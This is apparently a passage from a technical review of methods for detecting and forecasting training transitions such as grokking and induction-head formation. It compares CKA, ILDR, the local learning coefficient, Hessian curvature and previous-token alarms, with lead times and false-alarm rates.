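In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) computed CKA between many pairs of epochs over training runs of 4,000 epochs. Their image classifiers included a convolutional network, ResNet-18, and a vision transformer, and in some runs 20% of the training labels were wrong. They plotted each layer's scores as a square map with training time on both axes. Blocks of high similarity along the diagonal mark periods when the representation changed little, and the boundaries between them show where it changed faster.

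The paper relates the blocks to three phases: learning general features, memorising mislabelled or unusual images, and continuing to train after fitting all the training data. The blocks matched these phases across most layers of the vision transformer, but only in some layers of ResNet-18. They were also clearer with plain gradient descent than with the optimiser Adam.

The maps help find periods of change, but they are weaker evidence that the phases are real. Sharon and Dar marked the boundary between the first two phases by hand, partly by looking at the CKA maps, so some agreement between that boundary and the blocks in the maps is expected. They set the second boundary independently, at the point where training error fell below 0.1%. These are also not grokking runs, so they cannot show whether CKA would change before a delayed rise in test accuracy.

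One of their results also shows that CKA does not measure training progress. When they trained ResNet-18 with Adam until it fitted its training data perfectly, the first layer ended up more similar to its random initialization than to its state at the best earlier stopping point.

A simpler similarity measure does reveal structure early in grokking networks. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) compares the embedding vectors of every pair of numbers in a modular addition network, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). Diagonal bands began to appear in the grid of similarities after 300 epochs, around the time the network had memorised its training data, and were visible long before it grokked. The rotation algorithm would produce these bands. If the network places *a* and *b* on a circle, their similarity depends only on *a* − *b*, so it is the same along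 each diagonal.

When the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values, no bands appeared and grokking did not occur. Unlike restricted loss, the grid requires only the current weights, so a monitor could use it during training. Researchers would still have to decide how strong the bands must be to trigger an alarm.

### ILDR as an alarm for grokking

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, took that further step for a measure of how well a network separates different answers. ILDR stands for inter/intra-class distance ratio. For addition modulo 97, a class consists of all the held-out questions with the same answer. Researchers average the activations in each class to find its centre, then compute

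ILDR = (average squared distance between class centres) / (average squared distance from examples to their own centre)

Suppose one class has activations 0 and 2 and another has 4 and 6. Their centres are 1 and 5, so the squared distance between them is 16. Every example is 1 away from its class's centre, so the average squared distance within a class is 1 and ILDR is 16/1 = 16. If every example moves halfway towards its centre, the average squared distance within a class falls to 0.25 and ILDR rises to 64.

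Golwala computed the ratio (ILDR) every 100 steps on the last activations before the output layer of a small transformer. The alarm went off when ILDR exceeded 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and the event was the first time held-out accuracy exceeded 95%. Golwala chose the threshold on one separate run and kept it fixed, which makes this a fairer test than picking a turning point from a finished curve.

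The first of two baselines raised an alarm when the weight norm fell below 75% of its value at step 3,000. The second tracked a slow-moving average of the gradient, a quantity taken from a method called Grokfast, and raised an alarm when the average fell below half its value at step 3,000.

| Runs | Event | ILDR alarm | Weight-norm alarm | Grokfast alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 97, average of 8 seeds | Step 5,100 | 950 steps before | 450 after | 1,862 after |
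| Division modulo 97, one run | Step 9,100 | 2,900 before | 700 after | 800 after |
| Composition of permutations, one run | Step 20,200 | 14,800 before | 12,600 before | 12,500 before |
| 40% of pairs used for training, one run | Step 3,000 | 500 after | 800 after | 700 after |
| 50% of pairs used for training, one run | Step 3,100 | Same step | 2,300 after | Same step |

The eight-seed comparison is the strongest evidence. ILDR came 500 to 1,300 steps before the event in every run, while the weight norm always came after it. The Grokfast signal came before it in three runs and after it in five. On permutations, however, all three signals came more than 12,000 steps early, so ILDR's long lead there is not an advantage over the other two.

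The results from the two runs with more training data are partly due to the alarm rule, which needs a baseline from step 3,000 and so cannot give a warning for a network that has already generalised by then.

The lead is also less impressive when compared with the ordinary accuracy curve. In five further runs, Golwala measured held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm and found 7.1%, 31.6%, 35.2%, 36.5% and 99.3%. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, so anyone watching held-out accuracy would have seen clear improvement soon after the alarm, if not before it. Computing ILDR requires the same labelled held-out examples as that curve, so an early threshold on test accuracy or test loss would have been a more demanding baseline than the weight norm.

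Because the accuracies vary widely, the alarm does not predict how soon a network will generalise. These experiments also do not give a false-alarm rate, because they include no set of undisturbed runs in which grokking never happens.

Golwala also changed the training settings for 500 steps after the alarm, using three seeds. Raising the learning rate fivefold moved the event from step 5,567 to step 4,900 on average, and cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed it to step 16,267. The delay is too large to be chance, but the speed-up might be, because the same seed without any intervention reached the event at step 5,000 in one experiment and 6,400 in another. Every intervention began at the alarm, so the results do not show whether the same changes would have had similar effects earlier or later.

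### Missing measurements for induction heads

The closest probe result for induction heads comes from the binding study. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, a probe on a middle layer did not reliably improve over training and ended at or below its baseline of 16.7%. But *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) used circuit scores to track public checkpoints of models of these two sizes and found that the induction circuit formed sharply between about 1 and 4 billion tokens. A model can therefore form induction heads without making this kind of in-context information linearly readable at that layer.

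The word-category probes in *Learning to Read Out* have onsets at or before step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, about the step at which Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in the Pythia models. This agreement in timing is weak evidence about induction, because the probes test for types of word and not for anything the induction circuit is known to use.

Representational similarity measures have not been tested directly on induction-head formation either. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses correlations between activations at different checkpoints to find shifts during language-model training, but it studies the development of linguistic features. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) examines induction-head formation in a 14-million-parameter model with checkpoints every 100 steps, but its measure compares losses instead of activations. The researchers made many small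 changes to the weights and recorded whether the losses on different tokens rose and fell together. This correlation increased suddenly between repeated tokens in different sequences, as one would expect if a single mechanism had begun to predict them all.

One could probe for the identity of the previous token after the first layer, since the induction head depends on that information. This experiment would need the untrained control because even a head with random weights mixes earlier tokens into the current position, so the previous token may be partly readable before a previous-token head exists.

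## The local learning coefficient and what it showed

The local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on how much a network's weights can change before the loss gets worse. It doesn't require labels beyond those in the training data, as a linear probe does, or knowledge of the mechanism, as a circuit score does. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings give the same predictions.

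### How the low-loss region shrinks

In a model with a single weight *w* whose best value is 0, there is a range of *w* in which the loss is within a tolerance ε of its minimum. If the loss is *w*², the range runs from −√ε to √ε, so its length is 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4). The LLC is the exponent of ε, 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

| Loss | Length of the range at ε = 0.01 | Length at ε = 0.0001 | LLC |
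|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| 100*w*² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| *w*⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| 0 everywhere between −1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The LLC depends on how fast the range shrinks as the tolerance falls, rather than on its width. The valley of 100*w*² is ten times narrower than that of *w*², but both ranges become ten times shorter when the tolerance falls a hundredfold, so the two valleys have the same LLC. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against thinking of the LLC as a valley's width.

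With many weights, the range becomes a volume V(ε), and for small tolerances

V(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1).

Here λ is the LLC, *c* is a constant, and *m* is the multiplicity, a second geometric quantity that matters much less. When each weight adds its own term to the loss, their contributions to the LLC add up, so the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A model with *d* weights that all behave like *w*² has an LLC of *d*/2, and a weight with no effect contributes nothing. Twice the LLC is therefore roughly the number of weights the solution uses, so researchers treat a lower value as a sign of a simpler solution.

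### Why a simpler solution might win

The theoretical reason to expect networks to favour a low LLC comes from Bayesian inference. Instead of choosing one set of weights, Bayesian inference gives every possible set a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. A region of weights can have a high total probability because it fits well or because it contains a lot of low-loss volume. The free energy of a region combines the two, and a lower free energy means a higher probability. For *n* training examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

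free energy ≈ *n* × loss + λ log *n*.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, while solution B fits slightly better, with a loss of 0.09, but has an LLC of 20.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 34.5 = 134.5 | 90 + 138.2 = 228.2 | A |
| 100,000 | 10,000 + 57.6 = 10,057.6 | 9,000 + 230.3 = 9,230.3 | B |

The switch from A to B happens at about 14,400 examples. It is abrupt because almost all the probability is in whichever region has the lower free energy. In this kind of switch, the loss falls and the LLC rises.

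If two solutions fit the data equally well, the loss terms cancel and the solution with the lower LLC is more probable. This makes the theory attractive for grokking, where memorising and generalising networks both have a training loss near zero.

However, the formula does not predict when the transition will happen, because it describes what changes as the number of examples grows, whereas a grokking network sees the same examples throughout training. Gradient descent is also not Bayesian inference. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the LLC to rank the solutions a network could reach, and treat the timing of the move between them as dependent on the optimiser.

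### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Researchers can't directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions, so they sample weights near a checkpoint and record how much the loss rises.

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights.
2. Take a small step that combines three things: a move that lowers the loss on a batch of data, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, then average the loss over the weights visited.
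4. Subtract the checkpoint's own loss and multiply by *n*β.

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss holds the weights in place against the noise. Where the LLC is low, the noise can push the weights in many directions without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low too.

The single-weight examples show why multiplying by *n*β works. If the loss is *w*² and we ignore the pull towards the checkpoint, a long enough walk visits each *w* with probability proportional to exp(−*n*β*w*²). The average of *w*² over this bell curve is 1/(2*n*β), so multiplying by *n*β gives 1/2. The same calculation for the loss *w*⁴ gives 1/4.

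The two main studies chose different settings for this procedure.

| Setting | Hoogland and colleagues, language model | Cullen and colleagues, modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent walks per checkpoint | 20 | 3 |
| Steps per walk | 200 | 600, after discarding the first 100 |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| *n*β | about 22 | 30 |
| Strength of the pull | 100 in the text, 200 in the list of settings | 5 |

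When Cullen and colleagues varied only the strength of the pull and the step size on one trained network, the LLC estimates changed by orders of magnitude. They conclude that researchers can compare estimates only if they keep these settings constant, and that even then the absolute values are hard to compare with theoretical predictions. How the LLC changes over training is therefore more informative than its absolute value.

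The procedure also takes a lot of compute. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 6 GPU hours to train their two-layer language model and about 200 to estimate its LLC across all the checkpoints. For additional runs, they reduced the compute by using fewer walks. Estimation then took about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips, compared with 1.5 hours for training on the same hardware.

### Checkpoints are not minima

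The LLC is defined at a local minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A network in the middle of training is not at such a point, so its weights can drift to a region of lower loss during the estimate. The average loss may then be lower than the checkpoint's own, and the estimate can become negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

A stronger pull towards the checkpoint prevents this drift, and Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by making the pull strong enough. They acknowledge that they cannot explain why the method works away from a minimum. They raise the possibility that it measures the LLC of a function other than the loss, one that does have a minimum at the current weights.

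*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* adds that nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so the estimates can't be checked against it, and that the order of two estimates is more trustworthy than their values. This seems reasonable, but it means that the case for the LLC as a tracking method depends on whether its curve changes when something else in the network does.

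### Five stages in a language model

Hoogland and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights and no MLPs, the simplest kind of model that forms induction heads. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of varied text and plotted the estimated LLC against the number of steps. They then divided training into stages at the plateaus, the points where the curve levels off or turns round. They looked for matching changes in the network's behaviour and attention heads only after they had set these stages.

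| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use information about position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, and the LLC fell |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
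| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The evidence for the first two stages is behavioural. Around step 900, the model's predictions came closest to matching simple statistics about pairs of tokens, only 0.3 nats above the best possible score on that measure. Removing positional information barely changed the loss before then but increased it afterwards.

The rest of the table covers the induction circuit. Circuit scores for the two previous-token heads rose during both LM3 and LM4, while those for the two induction heads rose during LM4. The in-context learning score also improved during LM4.

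The heads that would later make up the circuit began to connect earlier, during LM2, according to their composition scores. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. This is slightly too strong, since their own results show some first-layer heads already attending more to the previous token during LM2. But the composition scores do show that the circuit started to develop before step 6,500, and no feature of the LLC curve marks when this began.

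The LLC fell during LM3, so the network became simpler by this measure just as it began to build a new circuit. This is the most surprising part of the result, because the free energy example implies that a transition should lower the loss and raise the LLC. The theory does allow a fall, since lowering the LLC at constant loss also lowers the free energy. Still, Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of such stages an open problem, and suggest only that this one may involve interactions between heads.

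The researchers had a more concrete possible explanation for the fall in the LLC in a second experiment, where a small transformer learned to fit linear relationships from examples in its input. Its LLC also fell late in training. At the same time, many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, shrank to zero. Other weights that act through them then had little or no effect on the output, which would lower the LLC. The researchers do not know whether this accounts for the whole fall.

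### Could the curve have given a warning?

The LLC started to fall at step 6,500, and the induction heads started to form at step 8,500. There are several reasons not to read this 2,000-step difference as a lead time.

Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries by fitting a smooth curve to the LLC estimates from the whole run and calculating its slope on a logarithmic time scale. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or came near zero without changing sign. The fitted curve at step 6,500 depends partly on estimates from later checkpoints, so this method identifies boundaries only in retrospect. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and the threshold for counting a slope as near zero. A version that used only past checkpoints might work, but researchers could recognise a turn only after the curve had fallen for a while.

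The boundary also moves with the settings used to estimate the LLC. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* re-estimated the LLC of the same training run on different kinds of text, with *n*β increased from 23 to 30. The fall ran from step 5,500 to step 8,000 on some kinds of text and flattened out on others, including simple children's stories and several human languages. The researchers think the new settings are more likely than the new text to be the cause. In either case, the supposed warning shifted by 1,000 steps, or disappeared, without any change to the network.

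The LLC can also fall when no induction heads form. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer model on the same text, and its estimated LLC dropped between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a bump in the loss. One-layer models of this kind cannot form the induction circuit. A monitor that treated a falling LLC as a sign that induction was coming would have raised a false alarm on this run.

The bump is also a slight problem for the loss curve as a method, because Olsson and colleagues saw none in their one-layer models. Hoogland and colleagues' one-layer and two-layer models both had an unusually small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, which makes pairs of tokens repeat more often. They suspect that this made the early plateau in the two-layer model more prominent, and it could have affected the one-layer model too.

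The order of the stages is more reliable than their exact timing. The LLC curve showed the first four stages in all five runs, each with a different random seed. In three of the runs, the last stage split into further parts, but the estimates are noisy late in training and the researchers draw no conclusions from this.

### Measuring one head at a time

A single LLC for the whole network cannot show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* therefore introduces two refinements, which it applies to the same language model and training run. The first measures the LLC of one head by varying only that head's weights. The second shows what a head has learned about a particular kind of text by computing the loss on that text instead of on the training data.

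The model has 16 heads. By the end of training, two were previous-token heads, two were induction heads and one mostly attended to the current token. The other 11 had memorised multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent, such as "neither" and "nor". The researchers identified these roles by removing each head and examining which predictions worsened most.

They then grouped the heads automatically, using only the shape of each head's LLC curve over training, and the groups matched the heads' roles. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams ended with a higher LLC, while the induction heads, which follow a simple rule, ended with a lower one. This is some of the best evidence that the LLC meaningfully measures complexity, because the two classifications use different information. The grouping used the full curves, so it does not show that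 the method can detect these roles early in training.

The refined measurements also showed that the two induction heads, numbered 6 and 7, formed at different times, which the overall curve had hidden. On computer code, the LLC of head 6 peaked several thousand steps later than that of head 7. To check this, the researchers removed one head at a time and measured the in-context learning that remained. In each case, the improvement came when the LLC of the remaining head peaked. The apparent single stage between steps 8,500 and 17,000 therefore contains at least two events.

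At the end of training, the two heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but head 6 had a much higher LLC on code. The researchers therefore predicted that head 6 had specialised in patterns common in code. When they removed it, the model's predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

The most interesting finding is a circuit the researchers had not known about. They measured how much each head had learned about the simple multigrams that a one-layer model can predict. During LM3, this quantity began to fall in the first-layer multigram heads and rise in the second-layer ones. The researchers suspected that the first-layer heads were predicting fewer simple multigrams and instead helping the second layer predict harder ones.

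They tested this idea on brackets. One second-layer head specialises in closing them, and removing it sharply increased the loss on sentences with parentheses. They then blocked only the information that this head receives from the first-layer multigram heads. This also increased the loss when one pair of brackets was inside another, starting at about the point in training that the LLC curves had suggested. By the end of training, blocking this information had little effect on brackets that were not nested.

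Circuit scores could not have led to this discovery because they start from a known mechanism. The LLC helped the researchers decide where to look, but they still needed ablations, composition scores and a close reading of examples to work out what the heads were doing.

### The LLC during grokking

Cullen and colleagues trained their two-layer squaring networks on addition modulo 53, using about 40% of the 2,809 possible questions. The main experiment used 1,024 hidden neurons and 100 random seeds, far more than most studies of grokking use.

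The network memorised its training questions almost immediately but took a long time to generalise. Averaged over the 100 seeds, the LLC rose to a peak during this delay and then declined as held-out accuracy climbed. The LLC curve closely resembled the held-out loss curve, even though Cullen and colleagues computed the LLC from training data alone. They saw similar patterns with other moduli, network widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

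The local learning coefficient has an advantage over ILDR because it doesn't require labelled held-out examples. The training loss barely changes during grokking, but the loss at slightly altered weights apparently does change.

It is less clear how much warning the LLC gives. On the averaged curves, the peak came before the rise in held-out accuracy, but Cullen and colleagues don't report lead times for individual runs. They also don't set an alarm threshold or measure false alarms. A monitor could detect the peak only after the LLC had started to decline, and most of the decline happened while the network was already generalising. The experiment supports using the LLC to follow grokking from the training data, but not yet to forecast it.

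Cullen and colleagues also examined how the learning rate affects the delay. They measured the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and held-out accuracy over a run, counting only runs that ended with at least 95% held-out accuracy. Higher learning rates gave less severe grokking and a lower peak in the LLC. One explanation is that larger steps keep the network out of complicated memorising solutions. The researchers stress that this is an interpretation and that they did not derive it from the theory.

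A different measure of complexity gives a similar result. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* counts "effective features" in a network's activations. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, is trained to break each activation vector into a few active features chosen from a large set. The count depends on how evenly the total activity is spread over that set. Four equally active features count as four, but if one of them dominates, the count is little more than one. During grokking, this number fell sharply when the network generalised. The activations therefore also became simpler, although this was a different network from the one discussed above.

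### Formulas that give the wrong order

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising solution with a lower one. They also derive formulas for the LLC of both solutions in terms of the modulus *p* and the number of hidden neurons *K*. For their main experiment, with *p* = 53 and *K* = 1,024, the formulas give the memorising solution a lower LLC than the generalising one.

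| Solution | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower limit | *p*(2*p* − 1)/2 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, upper limit | *pK*/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalising, generic case | *K*(3*p* − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The generic generalising solution is about three times as complex as the most complex memorising one because the two formulas cover different sets of weights. The memorising formula assumes that the first layer stays fixed at its random starting values, so it covers only the 54,272 weights in the second layer, and its upper limit is half that number. The generalising formula lets both layers vary, so it covers all 162,816 weights, and its upper limit is 81,408. The generic value is close to this limit. It falls short only because each neuron's weights can change in one direction without affecting the network's answers, as when its input weights are doubled and its output weights are divided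 by four.

"Generic" here means that all the neurons do different things. Cullen and colleagues call the result a reference value and point out that a trained network can have a lower LLC if fewer of its neurons are effectively distinct. Each distinct neuron adds (3*p* − 1)/2, or 79, to the LLC. The generalising solution would therefore fall below the upper limit for memorising only if at most 343 of its 1,024 neurons were distinct, and below the lower limit only if at most 35 were.

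That is plausible for a network that adds using a few frequencies. However, the researchers also found that the final LLC grows in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, which they take to mean that a wide network is not just a small one with redundant neurons added. Both observations could be true if the number of distinct neurons grows with the width but stays below about a third of it. The researchers did not measure that number, and the estimated LLC values can't resolve this because they depend so heavily on the settings.

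The decline of the LLC during grokking is therefore an experimental result that the formulas do not explain. The formulas would support the proposed account only if combined with evidence about how many neurons the trained network uses.

### Comparison with curvature

Curvature is a much older way to describe the shape of the loss around a solution. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. With a single weight *w*, the trace at the minimum is 2 for a loss of *w*² and 200 for a loss of 100*w*², although both have an LLC of 1/2. For a loss of *w*⁴, the trace is 0, the same as for a weight with no effect on the loss. In theory, the trace should therefore miss distinctions that the LLC captures.

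In the language model, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* found that the Hessian trace appeared to detect the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at step 6,500. That boundary matters for induction heads because previous-token heads began to form there. After step 17,000, the trace kept rising while the LLC mostly stopped increasing. Curvature measurements for individual heads were also noisier than LLC measurements and separated the types of head less clearly. In Hoogland and colleagues' linear-relationship model, statistics based on the Hessian missed three of the four boundaries.

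In the grokking experiment, however, the LLC and the trace followed each other closely until the network had generalised, and both peaked before then. After accuracy levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the network kept getting simpler while its loss became more sensitive to the weights it still used.

In these runs, the LLC had no visible advantage over the trace for detecting grokking in advance. The trace is also easier to set up because it depends much less on the choice of settings. The LLC was more useful for language models, where it revealed a stage that curvature did not.

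### A test with no transition

Most of these studies looked only at runs with a transition, so they could not reveal false alarms. A 2026 forum post reported a small test that included runs without a transition. It used a toy network that compresses several input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The transition of interest was a jump in the effective rank of the weights from about 1.81 to 2.00.

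Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings but different seeds showed a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run, as one would hope. But the features had emerged much earlier, at around step 700, and the higher LLC coincided with the later jump in rank.

The test then changed how often the input features were zero, so that the network kept two features and had no transition. The LLC drifted about three times as much over training as it had under the usual settings. An alarm based on the total change in the LLC would therefore have responded more strongly without a transition than with one.

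This experiment was informal and used a very small network. Changing the inputs also changes the loss function, so the size of the drift may not be comparable between the two conditions. The test bears less directly on how Hoogland and colleagues use the LLC, because they look for plateaus rather than the total amount of change. It did not examine whether plateaus also appear without a transition, which would be worth checking in language models, for example in runs like those Howe trained on text without repetition.

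## Which signals came first, and how often they were wrong

Howe's blocked runs, in which induction heads could not form, make it possible to count false alarms as well as measure lead times.

### Forecasting induction heads run by run

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in random seed. They learned from text in an artificial language in which the current token determines how likely each next token is, and passages recur within a text. The distance between a passage and its repetition varied, because an earlier design had let the models copy from a fixed distance without an induction head. The models reached the event, a 2-nat advantage on repeated sequences, between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

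The alarm went off when any first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. Howe compared its timing with that of two other signals from the same runs.

| Signal | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early, gradual improvement at copying | −0.03 | |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the alarms occurred in the same order across runs as the events. The loss threshold ranks the runs as well as the previous-token score does, but only because it detects the drop while it is happening. In at least one run its alarm came 25 steps too late, even though Howe picked the best threshold after seeing the runs. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone and acknowledges that this was a mistake.

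The previous-token alarm came between 825 and 1,125 steps before the event, so Howe could use it to forecast the event's timing. Using 15 of the runs for calibration, Howe predicted that the event would come 975 steps after the alarm, give or take 150. In all 15 of the other runs, the event came within that range.

This result is impressive, but the runs did not differ much. Guessing step 6,525 for every run would have been off by at most 875 steps, or about 13%.

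Howe then tested the rule on new kinds of runs without changing it. The forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs with wider models and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

### A language that sets off false alarms

Ten of Howe's blocked runs used text without repetition, and another five used one-layer models. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe had expected models trained on the text without repetition to form previous-token heads and cause false alarms. But each token in that text depended only on the one before it, so when predicting the next token, a model gained nothing by attending to any token before the current one.

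Howe therefore designed a second language in which each token has more than one set of probabilities for what follows, and the token before it determines which set applies. In this language, previous-token heads formed whether or not the model could go on to develop induction, and the alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Ordinary text resembles the second language in this respect, so it would be risky to rely on the previous-token score alone as a warning signal in a real language model.

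The false alarms disappeared when Howe required both a high previous-token score and some early improvement at copying in the same evaluation. Copying alone was also unreliable, giving brief premature alarms in 2 of 10 runs. The combined alarm correctly ranked all 10 runs that developed induction, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

Across both languages, the combined alarm never went off in 33 blocked runs. Howe calls its false-alarm rate "certified", which is a strong word for a sample of this size. An alarm that wrongly went off in 8% of such runs would still have about a 6% chance of staying silent in all 33.

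### From a fixed delay to a fixed share

The 975-step rule no longer held when Howe changed how fast the models learned. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size (the number of passages in each update) made it 2.35 times as long.

The alarm's position relative to the event was much more stable. In 80 runs whose event times differed by up to a factor of three, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way to the event, with a range of 73.9% to 89.8%. From this range, Howe derived a new rule that the event comes at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The rule held in all 5 runs with a learning rate that Howe had not used before.

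The new rule is less precise. If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the forecast window runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800. That window is 1,250 steps wide, compared with 300 under the fixed rule, and the earliest and latest events in the original 30 runs were only 1,750 steps apart. The rule is therefore most useful for settings that nobody has tried before, since in familiar settings you could predict the event almost as well from a few earlier runs.

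Nobody knows why the alarm comes at about 84%. Howe hypothesizes that induction competes for the same weight updates with other patterns in the text, which would lengthen the time before and after the alarm by the same factor.

### Predicting the date from the settings

A forecast can also come before training begins. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, gives an equation for the number of updates before induction heads start to form:

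updates ≈ 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

Here *B* is the batch size and *C* is the context size, the number of tokens in each passage. For batches of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the equation gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For batches of 128 such passages, it gives about 1,300 updates, or 170 million tokens. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens.

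The researchers dated each transition by fitting straight segments to the prefix-matching curve and taking the first bend. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. Repeating six of the settings with two more seeds each also changed the dates very little.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates how good the predictions are. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by the number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million across runs. Even a rule that predicted the same number of updates for every run would have produced a high correlation.

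The equation predicts the same date for all 30 of Howe's original runs, so it cannot explain why induction heads formed earlier in some runs than in others. It also predicts a date for models that never form them. No induction heads appeared in models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and the researchers left those models out when they fitted the equation.

For the question of whether the heads form at all, they fitted a second formula to 60 models trained on artificial text. It uses how often a token reappears in a passage with a different token in between (frequency) and how often it is then followed by the same token as before (reliability). The dividing line is

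reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

The same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are such reappearances, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. Together, the two formulas could in principle forecast whether induction will appear and roughly when, but the second comes from models with a context of just 64 tokens.

### Pythia and OLMo

Howe also looked for the previous-token signal in language models that other groups had trained and released with their checkpoints. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 by 1.07 billion tokens, when the models could hardly copy and their advantage on repeated sequences was 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, that advantage had risen to 9.7 nats.

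The alarm never came after the event. In four of the five sets, it came earlier than the best loss threshold, which gave one checkpoint of warning. But all five sets used the same batch and context sizes and changed at the same checkpoint, so they cannot show whether the signal distinguishes runs that change early from runs that change late. The smallest model later lost much of the ability, with its induction score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

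The two generations of OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same order.

| Model | Checkpoint with the alarm | Previous-token score | Advantage on repeated text | Checkpoint with the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1 | 8 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion tokens | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

The OLMo-1 result fits the configuration equation poorly. Aoyama and colleagues had excluded OLMo because they expected the transition to be over by its first available checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. For updates of 4 million tokens and a context of 2,048, their equation puts the start of the transition at about 1.3 billion tokens, yet the ability was still below Howe's threshold at 8 billion. Part of the difference could arise because their date marks when prefix matching starts to rise, while Howe's marks when behaviour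 reaches a set level. The equation may also not apply to every model family.

### Weight norm and content in 466 grokking runs

Howe developed these testing rules on 466 grokking runs, in which transformers learned modular arithmetic and MLPs learned to classify MNIST digits. Some runs included interventions, such as holding the weight norm at a fixed value. The interventions changed the time of grokking by up to a factor of about 100. Howe limited false alarms to 5% and then compared how far in advance each signal appeared.

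On ordinary MNIST runs, a forecaster that combined several signals predicted generalisation a median of 10,400 steps in advance, or 60% of the delay before generalisation. It gave no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. On new runs, including some with the norm held at an unfamiliar value, the lead was 18,000 steps.

Howe then set the thresholds on ordinary runs and tested them only on runs with interventions. The weight norm's median lead fell to zero. In ordinary runs, networks generalise when the norm is in a particular range, and the interventions kept it outside that range. To use invented numbers, suppose ordinary networks generalise soon after the norm falls below 30, so a researcher sets the alarm at 35. If the norm is held at 40 and the network generalises anyway, the alarm never goes off. The combined forecaster failed too, because it relied on the norm to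 avoid false alarms.

A content probe, which measures what the activations represent instead of how large the weights are, still had a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it is prone to false alarms when blocked runs resemble successful ones. Howe got the best compromise by counting the probe's alarm only when the weight norm was in a range where earlier studies had found generalisation possible. This gave a lead of 12,400 steps and missed no events.

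On the modular arithmetic runs, no forecaster stayed within the 5% limit. Some of these runs had formed the structure that the signals measure, but something else prevented them from generalising. These blocked runs scored higher on the signals than successful runs did before generalising. If, for example, blocked runs reach 0.8 on some measure and successful runs reach only 0.6 before they generalise, any threshold low enough to flag the successful runs in time also flags the blocked ones. A monitor would therefore need another signal to distinguish the two.

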